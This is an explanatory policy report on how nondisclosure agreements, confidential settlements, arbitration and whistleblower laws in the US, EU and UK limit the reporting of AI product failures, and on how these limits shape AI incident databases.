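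By then Tesla had apparently dropped the NDA. Jalopnik's *Tesla Does Away With The NDA On FSD Beta Footage* reports that Elon Musk, its chief executive, seemed to confirm on 11 October that the latest version no longer required one. The regulator's letter is dated the following day, so press coverage seems more likely than the formal demand to have prompted the change. Musk had also said publicly that he wasn't sure why the NDA existed.

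Testers had not taken the NDA very seriously. Videos of the software working badly were easy to find, and Tesla had not had them removed. The NDA may still have deterred more cautious testers, particularly those afraid of losing access to the software, but nobody can know how many videos they withheld.

### Consumer reviews and the 2016 Act

The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 gives individual customers a much broader right to criticise. It followed cases such as that of KlearGear, an online shop that demanded $3,500 from a Utah couple over a negative review.

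The Act covers form contracts, which are standard terms that a seller imposes on an individual without a real chance to negotiate. It voids any term that bans or penalises the customer's reviews, or that makes the customer hand over the copyright in them. Its definition of a review includes pictures and a "performance assessment", so it can cover benchmark results that customers produce themselves. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general enforce the Act. The Commission's first cases, in 2019, involved small businesses, including a flooring company and a horse-riding operator.

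Several exceptions limit its value for reporting AI failures:

- It does not cover contracts with employees or independent contractors.
- Companies can still sue for defamation.
- They can protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information.
- They can remove reviews from their own sites if these are abusive, unrelated to the product, or clearly false or misleading.

A paying chatbot subscriber can therefore post a dangerous answer and criticise the company for it. It is less clear whether the Act protects someone with a free account, because it refers to contracts used in "selling or leasing" goods or services. The Act does not protect the hospital, because it is not an individual and may have negotiated its contract. The Act also does not restrict terms about testing methods, so a company could still close an account over automated testing.

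Tesla's customers could plausibly have relied on the Act if Tesla had tried to enforce its NDA over a critical video, although the company might have argued that unreleased software was confidential. Tesla employees in the same programme would have had a weaker case. The EU and Britain have a more general rule that unfair standard terms do not bind consumers, and a ban on mentioning a dangerous fault would be hard to defend as fair.

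### What people give up when they settle

Someone harmed by an AI product may sue, and most lawsuits that get past the early stages end in a settlement. The company pays, usually without admitting fault, and the claimant drops the case. The agreement often keeps the amount secret. It may also forbid the claimant to discuss the facts of the case or criticise the company, and require them to return internal documents that the company handed over during the lawsuit.

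Much of a lawsuit normally stays public. A 2004 study by the Federal Judicial Center, the research body of the US federal courts, found that judges had sealed settlement agreements in fewer than one in 200 civil cases, and that the original complaint nearly always remained public. Most secrecy comes from agreements that the parties never file and from court orders that keep documents exchanged before trial confidential. Those documents may contain the best evidence, such as an engineer's email describing the fault a year before the injury.

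Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in Florida in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to a Character.AI chatbot, died by suicide. Court filings in January 2026 showed that the companies had agreed to settle her case and others brought by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The filings did not disclose the terms, so it is unclear whether the settlements limit what the families may say.

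Garcia's complaint, which quotes her son's conversations, remains public, as does a 2025 ruling that allowed most of her claims to proceed. But a trial could also have made executives testify under oath about what they knew and when, and let a jury decide whether the product had contributed to the death. Without that trial, other parents will have to establish those facts themselves.

### What arbitration hides and what regulators can still obtain

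Arbitration can keep even the complaint out of public view. OpenAI's recent consumer terms require arbitration for most disputes with US users unless the user opts out within 30 days. An arbitrator's decision generally sets no precedent for later claimants. But a user can usually describe the dispute afterwards unless the terms or the arbitrator require confidentiality.

A mother told a US Senate hearing in September 2025 that Character.AI had forced her family into arbitration, relying on terms her son had supposedly accepted at 15. She said those terms capped the company's liability at $100. The company denied that it had asserted that limit in her case or offered her that sum. Because arbitration is private, it is hard for outsiders to determine which account is right.

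California requires arbitration providers to publish data about consumer cases, including the company's name, the type of dispute, the result and any award. This can show that a company faces many claims, but not which version of its model failed or how. In the EU and Britain, consumer law makes it much harder for a company to bind consumers to arbitration before a dispute arises.

Regulators are not parties to these agreements, and public policy limits on contracts prevent the agreements from blocking regulators' investigations. In a 2002 case involving the restaurant chain Waffle House, the Supreme Court held that an employee's arbitration agreement did not stop a federal agency from suing the employer. Agencies can also demand documents. During a 2021 investigation covering about 765,000 Tesla vehicles, NHTSA asked for details of customer lawsuits, complaints and continuing arbitration,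 according to InsideEVs.

These powers help only if the agency knows to ask. An early warning may come from a customer, as it often does with cars. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for information about allegations that cars using Full Self-Driving had made manoeuvres that might break traffic laws (NHTSA, 2025). Few AI products have a regulator that has comparable powers and is looking for faults. Information an agency obtains may also remain secret. NHTSA's 2021 demand, for example, explained how Tesla could request confidential treatment for commercial information.

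### State limits on secret settlements

A few states restrict secrecy about dangers to the public. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act of 1990, among the strongest of these laws, forbids court orders that conceal a public hazard and makes agreements unenforceable to the extent that they conceal one. A hazard includes any product or procedure that "has caused and is likely to cause injury". The Act does not protect trade secrets that are relevant to the hazard. News organisations can challenge an agreement under the Act.

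Applying this definition to AI would produce disputes. If a chatbot had harmed a child, the company might argue that the danger no longer existed because it had since changed the model. Character.AI could point out that it stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in late 2025. A claimant might reply that other users still faced much the same risk. It is also uncertain how far Florida's restrictions on court orders apply in federal court, where Garcia brought her case.

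Washington State gives the public a right to information about hazardous products and lets courts approve confidentiality only if it serves the public interest. Texas presumes that court records are open, and its definition of court records can include an unfiled settlement that affects public health or safety, except for the amount paid. California, where many leading AI developers are based, has no equally broad law on dangerous products, and a bill to create one failed in 2022.

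### The case for confidential settlement

Confidentiality can help the injured person. A lawsuit about a chatbot may expose a child's private conversations or a patient's psychiatric history, and some families would rather accept less money than see those details in the press. Publicity about a large payment can also bring harassment and requests for money.

Companies may settle sooner if they can keep the terms private. A family facing medical bills may need $300,000 this year more than a chance at $1 million after three years of appeals. Settlement also spares claimants from testifying about a traumatic event.

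The company may pay extra for silence because secrecy makes later claims cheaper. Suppose it expects 20 similar claims, and publicity would add $50,000 to the cost of each. Secrecy is then worth up to $1 million to the company. If it pays the first family an extra $300,000, that family gains and the company saves $700,000, but the next 20 families, who have no part in the negotiation, lose $1 million between them. Secrecy may also lead to injuries among people who would have stopped using the product if they had known about the first case.

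Later claimants must also pay to uncover the same evidence again. Getting that evidence should become easier in the EU under the new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It allows courts to order a company to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has presented a plausible case.

Experience in South Carolina offers some evidence against the objection that openness would prevent settlements, though the objection is hard to test. The federal district court there stopped sealing settlements in 2002, and its chief judge at the time, Joseph Anderson, later reported that cases continued to settle. The change did not affect private confidentiality agreements, so companies could still pay claimants to stay silent.

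An agreement can preserve most of the privacy benefits without hiding the fault. It can keep the family's name, medical records and payment secret while leaving the claimant free to explain which product failed and how. A company might pay some claimants less for this limited silence. That seems a reasonable tradeoff when the fault is still injuring people, though the loss falls on someone who has already been hurt.

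## Which silencing clauses the law already voids

Florida's law on hidden hazards is unusual because it specifies what kind of information an agreement may not conceal. In most places, whether a promise to stay silent is binding depends on a general doctrine of contract law and a few statutes. These statutes mostly protect reports to the authorities, and they differ in whom they cover and who can enforce them.

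### How a court weighs a promise of silence

Judges can refuse to enforce a contract term that harms the public, even if both sides agreed to it freely. In *Town of Newton v. Rumery* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a promise is unenforceable if the harm to public policy outweighs the interest in enforcing it. Bernard Rumery had promised not to sue a town if it dropped a criminal charge against him. The Court enforced his promise, so the doctrine does not always release people from such agreements.

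The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, lists what judges should consider when deciding whether to enforce a term that conflicts with public policy. The factors favouring enforcement are the parties' justified expectations, any loss someone would suffer if the term were not enforced, and any special public interest in enforcing it. Judges weigh these against how firmly statutes and earlier decisions support the competing policy, whether refusing enforcement would advance that policy, how serious and deliberate any misconduct was, and how closely the misconduct is connected to the term.

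If the developer sued the engineer for telling a health regulator about the missing allergies, it would very probably lose, because patient-safety laws provide a strong policy reason not to enforce the clause and the regulator can keep the company's technical secrets confidential. If the engineer had instead posted a year of logs online, the judge would also have to consider patients' privacy, the company's trade secrets, and the fact that the engineer could have disclosed much less.

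Courts have decided similar cases. In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun* (1972), a federal appeals court refused to enforce an oil-well surveying company's promise of confidentiality. The company had found that a client's well ran under a neighbour's land and told the neighbour. The neighbour was a private party, but was also the apparent victim of a theft, which an AI evaluator or a newspaper usually is not.

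Mary Cafasso, who worked for a subsidiary of the defence contractor General Dynamics, copied almost 11 gigabytes of company files before bringing a fraud case. In 2011 another appeals court enforced her confidentiality agreement. The court left open the possibility of a whistleblower exception, but said anyone relying on one would have to justify taking the particular documents.

Employees usually find out whether a clause is enforceable only after the company sues them, because no official checks NDAs in advance and courts rule only on actual disputes. An engineer could ask a court for a ruling before speaking, but would have to show that a dispute already existed, pay for the case, and reveal the planned report to the employer. If the contract requires arbitration, a private arbitrator may decide instead, and that decision is hard to overturn. A court may also strike out only part of a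 clause, so an engineer who was free to tell the regulator may still owe damages for telling someone else.

Federal agencies have tried to reduce this uncertainty by publishing their views. GAO reports that a 2023 memo from the Federal Trade Commission's competition bureau called contract terms that impede investigations "contrary to public policy and therefore unenforceable". National Law Review's *Government Agencies Report Whistleblowers Increase Efficiency and Deter Fraud* (2026) quotes similar language from the Commission's 2024 policy statement on franchises. The Labor Department takes the same position on workers' reports to it. Its safety agency, OSHA, will not close a retaliation case settled on terms that restrict reports to the government.

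An agency's opinion would help an employee in court, but judges don't have to follow it. The Federal Trade Commission did not report to GAO that it takes action against restrictive NDAs themselves.

### Rule 21F-17 penalises the clause itself

Under SEC Rule 21F-17, in force since August 2011, a company can break the law by asking someone to sign a clause that impedes them from reporting possible securities violations to the SEC. The SEC can act even if the company has never sued anyone to enforce the clause.

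eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* forbids anyone to "take any action to impede an individual" from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. Its example is enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement. The main exception is for agreements that protect information about a lawyer's representation of a client. If an employee has contacted SEC staff, the rule also lets the staff talk to that employee without asking the company's lawyers.

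This wording protects former employees, contractors and customers as well as current staff. It also seems to bind anyone who tries to silence them, although Bishop, in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?*, questions whether the agency's authority extends that far. The rule protects only communication with the SEC, which is also the only body that can bring a case under it. The SEC can impose penalties and seek orders about a company's future conduct, but GAO notes that it can't reinstate a dismissed employee.

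In 2016 SEC staff listed terms that could contribute to a violation:

- a ban on disclosing confidential information with no exception for voluntary reports to the SEC;
- a duty to notify the company, or get its consent, before making a report;
- a statement by the employee that they have not assisted in any investigation of the company;
- a waiver of any whistleblower award.

A duty to notify the company can harm an investigation even if the employee is still free to report. Federal Trade Commission officials told GAO that advance notice lets the target prepare its answers and shape testimony.

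The SEC began actively enforcing the rule in 2015. In the first case, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000, according to *Rule 21F-17 Violations*, a guide from Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the law firm that represented the whistleblower. KBR had warned witnesses in internal investigations that they could be disciplined for discussing the matter without its legal department's approval. The SEC knew of no one the warning had stopped.

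Ballard Spahr (2023) reports that the SEC also fined Monolith Resources, an energy technology company, $225,000 over a waiver of whistleblower awards. Only 22 former employees had signed the waiver, and the SEC found no evidence that it had discouraged anyone from reporting. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Sanctions Privately Held Company for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* identifies Monolith as the first privately held company charged over such an agreement. That precedent matters for AI developers because many of them are privately held and raise large sums from investors.

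The largest penalty was for agreements with customers. From 2020 to 2023, J.P. Morgan Securities asked clients to sign a confidential release when it gave them a credit or settlement of more than $1,000. According to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024), hundreds of clients had to keep the underlying facts secret. They could answer the SEC's questions but could not contact it voluntarily. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings. A company that settled with people harmed by its AI product would run the same risk if the agreement stopped them from reporting a securities violation to the SEC.

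The J.P. Morgan case was one of 11 that the SEC brought in fiscal year 2024 over efforts to impede whistleblowers, the most in any year. GAO counts 32 such actions between the start of the programme in 2011 and November 2024. Schweller reports that the SEC has called the $18 million penalty the largest for a standalone violation of the rule. In January 2025 two affiliated investment advisers, known together as Two Sigma, agreed to pay a larger sum, $90 million, but for several violations at once. They had required departing employees to state that they had filed no complaint with a government agency, and had failed for years to fix known weaknesses in the computer models that guided their investments.

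The rule can apply to actions as well as contract terms. Ballard Spahr describes an earlier case in which a majority of the commissioners decided that restricting a whistleblower's access to company files was an unlawful impediment, even though the whistleblower had already contacted the SEC. By that reasoning, a developer could break the rule by cutting off an engineer's access to logs after the engineer reported to the SEC, even if it cited no agreement.

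### What the Foot Locker case says about enforcement in 2026

Enforcement has slowed since 2024 but continues. Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the SEC penalised the shoe retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that about 148 departing employees had signed. It was the first such case under the SEC's current chair, Paul Atkins, according to the article. The signers included senior executives and finance and legal staff, who are well placed to notice misconduct.

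Foot Locker's agreements allowed people to report to regulators but made them give up any award. The SEC treated this waiver as an impediment, although Freshfields' *The Foot Locker Signal in a Fragmenting Whistleblower System* (2026) notes that there was no evidence that anyone had enforced it or that it had deterred a report. Awards are available only in cases with sanctions above $1 million. In fiscal year 2025 the SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

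Foot Locker paid a $148,000 penalty, or $1,000 for each agreement, while Monolith had paid about $10,200 for each of its 22. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) calls Foot Locker's penalty a significant decrease from many earlier ones, though the SEC took into account the company's cooperation and prompt steps to comply. At the Foot Locker rate, an AI developer that got 500 departing workers to sign an unlawful clause would pay $500,000. That is a quarter of the $2 million in equity that one of those workers might fear losing, so the penalty alone would hardly deter a rich company. The publicity and the cost of an investigation might deter it more.

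The rule's reach is also in some legal doubt. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) observes that every case has ended in a settlement, so no court has decided whether the wording the SEC objects to impedes whistleblowers. A company with enough money and a strong enough objection could test this in court.

The SEC has fewer resources to pursue such cases than it did in 2024. The law firm Outten & Golden (2026) linked a slowdown in enforcement to a 17% cut in the agency's staff during fiscal year 2025. The SEC (2026) reported filing 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in the year to September 2026, compared with 583 two years earlier. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports that the agency has had only two commissioners since October.

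### Why the rule reaches AI failures only through investors

Rule 21F-17 protects reports about possible violations of securities law. A dangerous model is not in itself a violation, but the failure becomes a securities matter if the company misleads investors about it. If the developer knows about the missing allergies but tells investors that its summariser has passed hospital safety tests, the engineer can report this to the SEC, and no contract may impede the report. The engineer does not have to prove fraud, because the rule covers possible violations.

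The SEC rule probably does not help if the developer has told investors nothing misleading, even if the fault harms many patients. The faulty models in the Two Sigma case managed clients' money. An equally serious fault in a medical product might concern a health regulator but not the SEC.

Whistleblowers relied on this SEC rule in their 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements. This made sense because few federal agencies can punish companies for the clauses themselves. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission has a similar rule, but only for reports about the derivatives markets it oversees. Going to the SEC also meant presenting a dispute about AI safety as a matter of investor protection.

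### Trade-secret immunity

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives the engineer immunity under both federal and state trade-secret law for confidential reports to officials and lawyers, but it doesn't ban any clause. The officials can be federal, state or local, and they include police as well as regulators.

The immunity is broader than Rule 21F-17 because it covers any suspected violation of law and lets an employee show the evidence to their own lawyer before deciding whether to report. An employee who sues for retaliation can also use the secret in that case, under seal.

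However, the employee has to raise the immunity as a defence after the company sues. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. He argued that the Act protected him, but a federal judge in Massachusetts declined to dismiss the case because the court did not yet know what the documents contained or how he meant to use them. The judge also ordered him to return the documents.

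The Act requires employers to mention the immunity in contracts that govern confidential information, including those with contractors and consultants. The main penalty for leaving it out is mild. The company can still sue for trade-secret theft, but it can't recover punitive damages or legal fees from a person who never received the notice. No agency inspects contracts for compliance.

The immunity also refers specifically to trade-secret law, so a developer might sue for breach of contract instead, particularly over confidential emails that are not trade secrets. The engineer would then have to rely on the public-policy doctrine or another statute. The immunity does not excuse illegal access, such as using a colleague's password to reach the logs.

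### Labour law after *McLaren Macomb*

American labour law also makes some clauses unlawful before anyone enforces them. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees' right to act together over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. In its February 2023 *McLaren Macomb* decision, the National Labor Relations Board ruled against a Michigan hospital that had offered 11 permanently furloughed workers severance pay in return for broad confidentiality and non-disparagement promises. The Board held that merely offering such terms was unlawful, because they discouraged workers from using their rights.

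The Act protects disclosures to a wider range of recipients than securities law does. Employees can discuss their working conditions with colleagues, a union, the Board and sometimes the press. But the Act excludes supervisors, managers and independent contractors. It also may not cover a complaint that a model leaves out allergies, which is not obviously about working conditions. An engineer would have a better argument if the complaint were that the company overworked its safety team or punished people who found faults.

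Employees have to challenge these clauses by filing a charge with the Board, normally within six months, because they can't sue over them directly. The Board's general counsel then decides whether to pursue the charge. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the order against the hospital without endorsing the Board's broader change of approach.

By 2026, *McLaren Macomb* (2023) was the least dependable of these protections, and a departing engineer would be unwise to rely on it when deciding whether to speak. In February 2025, the Board's acting general counsel withdrew guidance based on a broad reading of the decision. For most of that year, the Board had too few members to decide cases. It has had a Republican majority since December 2025, and employment lawyers widely expected it to return to its more permissive 2020 approach.

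### California's general limits on secrecy

California gives employees more, and its rules apply well beyond AI. The most useful are these:

- Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code forbids any policy that stops employees from reporting suspected violations of law to a government or law-enforcement agency, or to someone inside the company with power to investigate.
- Section 232.5 forbids employers to make staff keep their working conditions secret, although it does not let them reveal trade secrets.
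- Section 12964.5 of the Government Code makes non-disparagement terms unenforceable if they stop employees from discussing "unlawful acts in the workplace". Separation agreements must also give people at least five business days to consult a lawyer.

Section 12964.5 has no list of approved recipients, so it can protect someone who talks to a journalist. Lawmakers were mainly concerned with harassment and discrimination, but the definition of unlawful acts also covers other conduct that the employee reasonably believes is unlawful. It is debatable whether a fault in a product sold to hospitals is an unlawful act "in the workplace." The section also exempts some negotiated settlements of claims that an employee has already brought.

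California courts also strike down confidentiality clauses so broad that they keep people from working in their field. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a quantitative trader had signed terms covering almost anything he might use in his profession. An appeals court ruled the terms void, but only after a slow and expensive process in which he lost in arbitration and a trial court confirmed the result.

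Employees, the state Labor Commissioner and the Attorney General can enforce parts of these rules. Under California's Private Attorneys General Act, workers can also seek civil penalties on the state's behalf. Google employees used the act to challenge the company's confidentiality policies in a case that began in 2016. Google later agreed to pay $27 million to settle, which, unlike the Foot Locker penalty, is large enough for a company's lawyers to take seriously.

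### The EU ban on waiving whistleblower rights

Article 24 of the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires member states to ensure that no agreement, policy or condition of employment can waive or limit the rights it creates, including an arbitration agreement signed before a dispute. A person who reports properly isn't liable for breaking a confidentiality duty if they had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach they reported.

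The Directive protects more people than most American laws. It covers former staff, job applicants, volunteers, shareholders, self-employed people and people working for contractors and suppliers, as long as they learned of the breach through work. National courts and authorities enforce it, and member states must penalise anyone who hinders a report. That requirement resembles Rule 21F-17, although national governments decide how severe the penalties are.

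But the Directive covers only breaches of EU law in listed fields, such as product safety, public health, consumer protection and data protection. Lawmakers have added the AI Act to that list, and some countries have extended their national laws further. The engineer can report to the company or to a designated authority. The Directive protects going public only if the authorities failed to act in time after a report, the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success.

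A private conversation with an outside evaluator fits none of these channels unless the company has appointed the evaluator to receive reports on its behalf. An engineer who tells a newspaper about an imminent danger may therefore have better protection than one who asks an evaluator to check the logs. The Directive was probably not written with organisations such as METR in mind.

### Section 43J and the UK reform of November 2026

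In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any agreement between a worker and an employer "in so far as it purports to preclude" a protected disclosure. The rest of the agreement remains in force. The section applies to settlement agreements as well as employment contracts, so an employer can't pay a departing worker to give up the right to report.

The protection depends on whom the worker tells. The tests are easiest for disclosures to the employer, a legal adviser or a regulator on an official list. A worker who tells anyone else, including the press or an evaluator, must generally believe that the information is substantially true, act reasonably and not speak for personal gain. They must also have a good reason for telling an outsider, such as having already told the employer or reasonably fearing that the employer would destroy the evidence. The tests are somewhat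 easier if the failure is exceptionally serious.

English judges had accepted a similar idea long before the statute. In *Initial Services v. Putterill* (1967), a former sales manager gave the *Daily Mail* documents about alleged price-fixing among laundry companies. The Court of Appeal refused to throw out his defence that the public interest justified the disclosure, even though he had gone to the press. He had to defend a lawsuit to get that ruling.

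Section 43J contains no penalty for an employer that uses a void clause. Lawyers who draft such clauses face some pressure, because the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, can discipline those who use NDAs improperly. The SRA repeated its position in November 2026, according to *UK government seeks to stem the use of NDAs to silence individuals* (So, 2026).

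*Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), a government announcement of 24 November, sets out two changes that will take effect in January 2027. Victims of crime will be able to speak to anyone, including the media, even if they have signed an NDA. Since October 2025 the law has already let them speak to the police, lawyers and certain support services. Confidentiality clauses in new agreements between workers and employers will also be void where they would silence someone who has experienced or witnessed workplace harassment.

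The government plans to set out next steps in 2027 for people outside ordinary employment, including freelancers. Layla Moran, a member of Parliament, had asked the prime minister for the change only the week before the announcement. In *NDAs must never be used to silence victims* (Moran, 2026), she welcomed the speed of the announcement but said that committing to the change was different from delivering it.

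The reform will matter for some AI incidents, though not for the hospital fault. If someone uses an image generator to make illegal sexual pictures of a woman and she later signs a confidential settlement, she will still be able to tell a journalist what happened.

### One clause against every rule

Consider a clause that an AI developer might put in an employment contract:

> During and after employment, the Employee will not disclose any non-public information about the Company's products, including faults and safety incidents, to any third party without the Company's written consent.

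Suppose the engineer reasonably believes that the missing allergies break a product-safety law and wants to hand over a short factual account. The table shows the probable effect of each rule on its own, assuming it applies where the engineer works.

| Rule | Regulator | Police | Evaluator | Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public-policy doctrine | Probably unenforceable | Probably unenforceable if a crime may have occurred | Usually enforceable | Usually enforceable |
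| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Unlawful as a limit on securities reports to the SEC; no effect on other reports | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| US trade-secret immunity | No trade-secret liability for a confidential report | No trade-secret liability for a confidential report | No protection | No protection |
| US labour law | Probably no effect on a product fault | Probably no effect | Probably no effect | Probably no effect |
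| California's general rules | Unenforceable | Unenforceable | Open to argument | Open to argument |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Unenforceable if the regulator is a designated authority | Unenforceable if the police are a designated authority | Probably enforceable | Unenforceable in an emergency or after the authorities fail to act |
| UK section 43J | Void if the regulator is on the official list for that subject | Void if the worker meets the wider tests | Void if the worker meets the wider tests | Void if the worker meets the wider tests |
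| UK reform from January 2027 | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The developer could fix most of the problems in the regulator and police columns by adding one sentence to the contract, stating that nothing in it prevents staff from reporting to public authorities, requires them to tell the developer when they do, or waives their right to a whistleblower award. Many American companies already include a similar sentence because of Rule 21F-17. To protect reports to evaluators, the contract would also have to name the evaluators staff may approach and the information staff may share with them, which no general law in the table requires.

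## How the restrictions shape incident databases

If the engineer who saw the missing allergies stays quiet because of a clause that no court would enforce, the fault may never reach an incident database. Researchers and insurers use these databases to compare companies and to judge whether AI failures are becoming more common. No study appears to have measured how many AI incidents are missing from them because of NDAs, so the argument that contracts distort the data relies on evidence about other kinds of report.

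### Evidence that clauses reduce reporting

GAO's finding that restrictive NDAs deter people is based on interviews with officials at four federal agencies that receive tips and with specialists at six organisations, including Whistleblower Aid and the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners. GAO chose the organisations for their experience, partly through referrals, so they are not a representative sample. When GAO writes "most", it may mean only four of the six.

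Some people told Federal Trade Commission officials that an NDA prevented them from talking to the agency, and some refused to cooperate, or limited their cooperation, because of one. Others helped only after alerting the company under investigation. In these cases the regulator lost information, or got it late, because of clauses that the Commission regards as unenforceable. GAO gives no count of these cases, and the officials could describe only people they had some contact with, so their account would leave out anyone who read their NDA and never called.

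The Commission also polices deceptive claims about AI products, so an engineer at an AI developer could easily face the same choice. But none of the six organisations specialises in AI, and the officials were describing their investigations in general.

In *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2026) measured what employees disclosed after some NDA clauses became unenforceable. Laws that stopped employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work took effect in California, New Jersey and Illinois between January 2019 and January 2020. The researchers used millions of reviews from Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers. They compared reviews from before and after the laws, in these states and elsewhere, and in industries where NDAs are common and industries where they are rarer. A national trend, such as the #MeToo movement,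 should affect all the states, so it should largely cancel out in the comparison.

Average ratings fell by about 6% and mentions of harassment rose by 24%, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026). Reviewers wrote about 8% more on their employers' drawbacks but no more on their strengths. Most of the fall in ratings came from firms that were already poorly rated, which suggests the clauses had inflated the worst employers' ratings the most.

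The researchers think it unlikely that the reviews worsened because workplaces did, since a company that can no longer hide misconduct has more reason to prevent it. An earlier version of the study, *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022), found that reviewers also became about 20% less likely to conceal details such as their job title, which is consistent with less fear of retaliation. Complaints to the federal agencies that handle discrimination and workplace safety seem to have risen too. *Building Human Capital*, a later study of the same kind of law, cites 2025 research that found a substantial increase in workplace safety inspections prompted by whistleblowers.

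This effect probably has the same direction in AI, where NDAs are also likely to be common. The 2022 version cites a survey in which they covered 70% of workers in professional, scientific and technical services, compared with 57% of all workers. The percentages don't carry over, though, partly because AI reports can be easier to trace. An anonymous review about a rude manager could come from hundreds of people, while a report that a model omits allergies from its summaries might point to the five people who can read the logs. The state laws also didn't change trade secret protections and weren't aimed at faulty products.

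Incident databases draw mostly on news, so a study of news coverage is in some ways more relevant. Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, looked at the same three states and counted articles about 2,293 listed companies from 2018 to 2021. After the laws took effect, companies based there received about 0.24 more articles a quarter than comparable companies elsewhere, or roughly one extra article a year for a company that would otherwise get about 16. The increase came from subjects such as lawsuits and crime, and coverage of company finances did not change. The new articles were also more negative.

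The evidence that employees caused this increase is weaker. The number of articles citing employees or anonymous sources rose by only 0.015 a quarter, although most conversations with journalists go unmentioned in print. Only three states changed their laws, so some other event in one of them could also have affected the result.

Holstead and colleagues found that the rise in non-financial news came entirely from companies that already got a lot of press. If the same holds for AI, weaker NDAs would lead to more reports of failures at OpenAI or Google, but hardly any more at a small supplier of hospital software.

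A clause can also change behaviour when it is unenforceable. Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2020), in *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts*, analysed a survey of about 11,500 American workers and found that people often cited a non-compete as an important reason for declining a competitor's offer, even in states that don't enforce such clauses. Prescott and Starr found that about 70% of employees in those states wrongly thought the clauses were enforceable, according to a review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship.

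*Noncompetes and Employee Mobility* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2018), a working paper from the same survey, examined why people treated the clause as binding. Employees who expected their employer to sue and the court to agree were nearly 60 percentage points more likely to turn down an offer because of the clause. Those whose employer had reminded them of it were 39 points more likely to do so, and controlling for reminders made the link with employees' beliefs much weaker. The strictness of state law was unrelated to whether employees saw the clause as a barrier.

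This finding about reminders seems relevant to departure letters like OpenAI's, which drew departing employees' attention to what they had to sign. But employers may be more likely to remind people they think are about to join a rival, so the survey can't show that the reminders themselves change decisions. About 67% of those who had ever signed a non-compete also said it had never affected a decision to stay or leave, which is a reason not to exaggerate the effect of these agreements.

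### How the databases gather cases

The AI Incident Database, a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, collects published reports and groups those about the same event under a numbered incident. Its editors define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. Anyone may submit a report. The database held 1,460 incidents in spring 2026, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). By mid-November the highest incident number on its home page was 1828. The database has evidently grown by a few hundred incidents since the spring, although the incident numbers are labels and do not give an exact total.

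The database's growth depends partly on where its editors look. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 148 new incident numbers for May to July, at least 15 of which concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. He had noticed manipulated videos around an election there and searched back through the local press. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. A similar search in another small country might well find as many incidents.

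*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which compares several collections, describes AIAAIC, an independent repository, as a hand-curated record of incidents and controversies from public sources. AIAAIC covers algorithms and automation as well as AI, so its entries can include both a dispute over a government's use of an algorithm and a fatal car crash.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is much larger because software gathers most of its entries. The software takes clusters of news articles about the same event and classifies each cluster as an incident or a hazard. In spring 2026 the monitor contained 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. By 5 December the combined total had risen roughly 35%, to about 19,660.

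Some of the OECD monitor's entries describe the same event, because its software processes articles in four-day windows and newspapers cover a big story for months. The monitor's total therefore reflects how much the press has written about AI harm, and it can't sensibly be compared with the AI Incident Database's total.

Combining databases doesn't solve the problem if they share sources. The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds its own labels to records from the AI Incident Database. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) drew 1,331 incidents involving children from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. All three rely mainly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reports. A journalist, litigant, regulator or platform described each incident, and the collection contains no child's own account.

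### Why internal failures and near misses are scarce

Suppose the hospital's model leaves out a penicillin allergy, and a nurse who knows the patient stops the prescription. The nurse might record the near miss in the hospital's safety system, and the engineer might see the omission in the developer's logs. Neither record is public, and contracts discourage both people from publishing what they know. If the same fault later kills a patient and the family sues, a newspaper may cover the case and a database may add one incident, although the model could have left out thousands of allergies by then.

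The AI Incident Database would accept the near miss, since its definition of an incident includes events that almost caused harm, but nobody outside the company hears of it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that the main databases contain only what people have published or volunteered, and that outsiders can't study causes or hold a developer to account when the records stay inside.

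News outlets also favour sudden, visible harm. They report a car crash the same day, but a teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot may never produce a reportable event. Contracts do not cause this gap, and stronger whistleblower rights would do little to close it.

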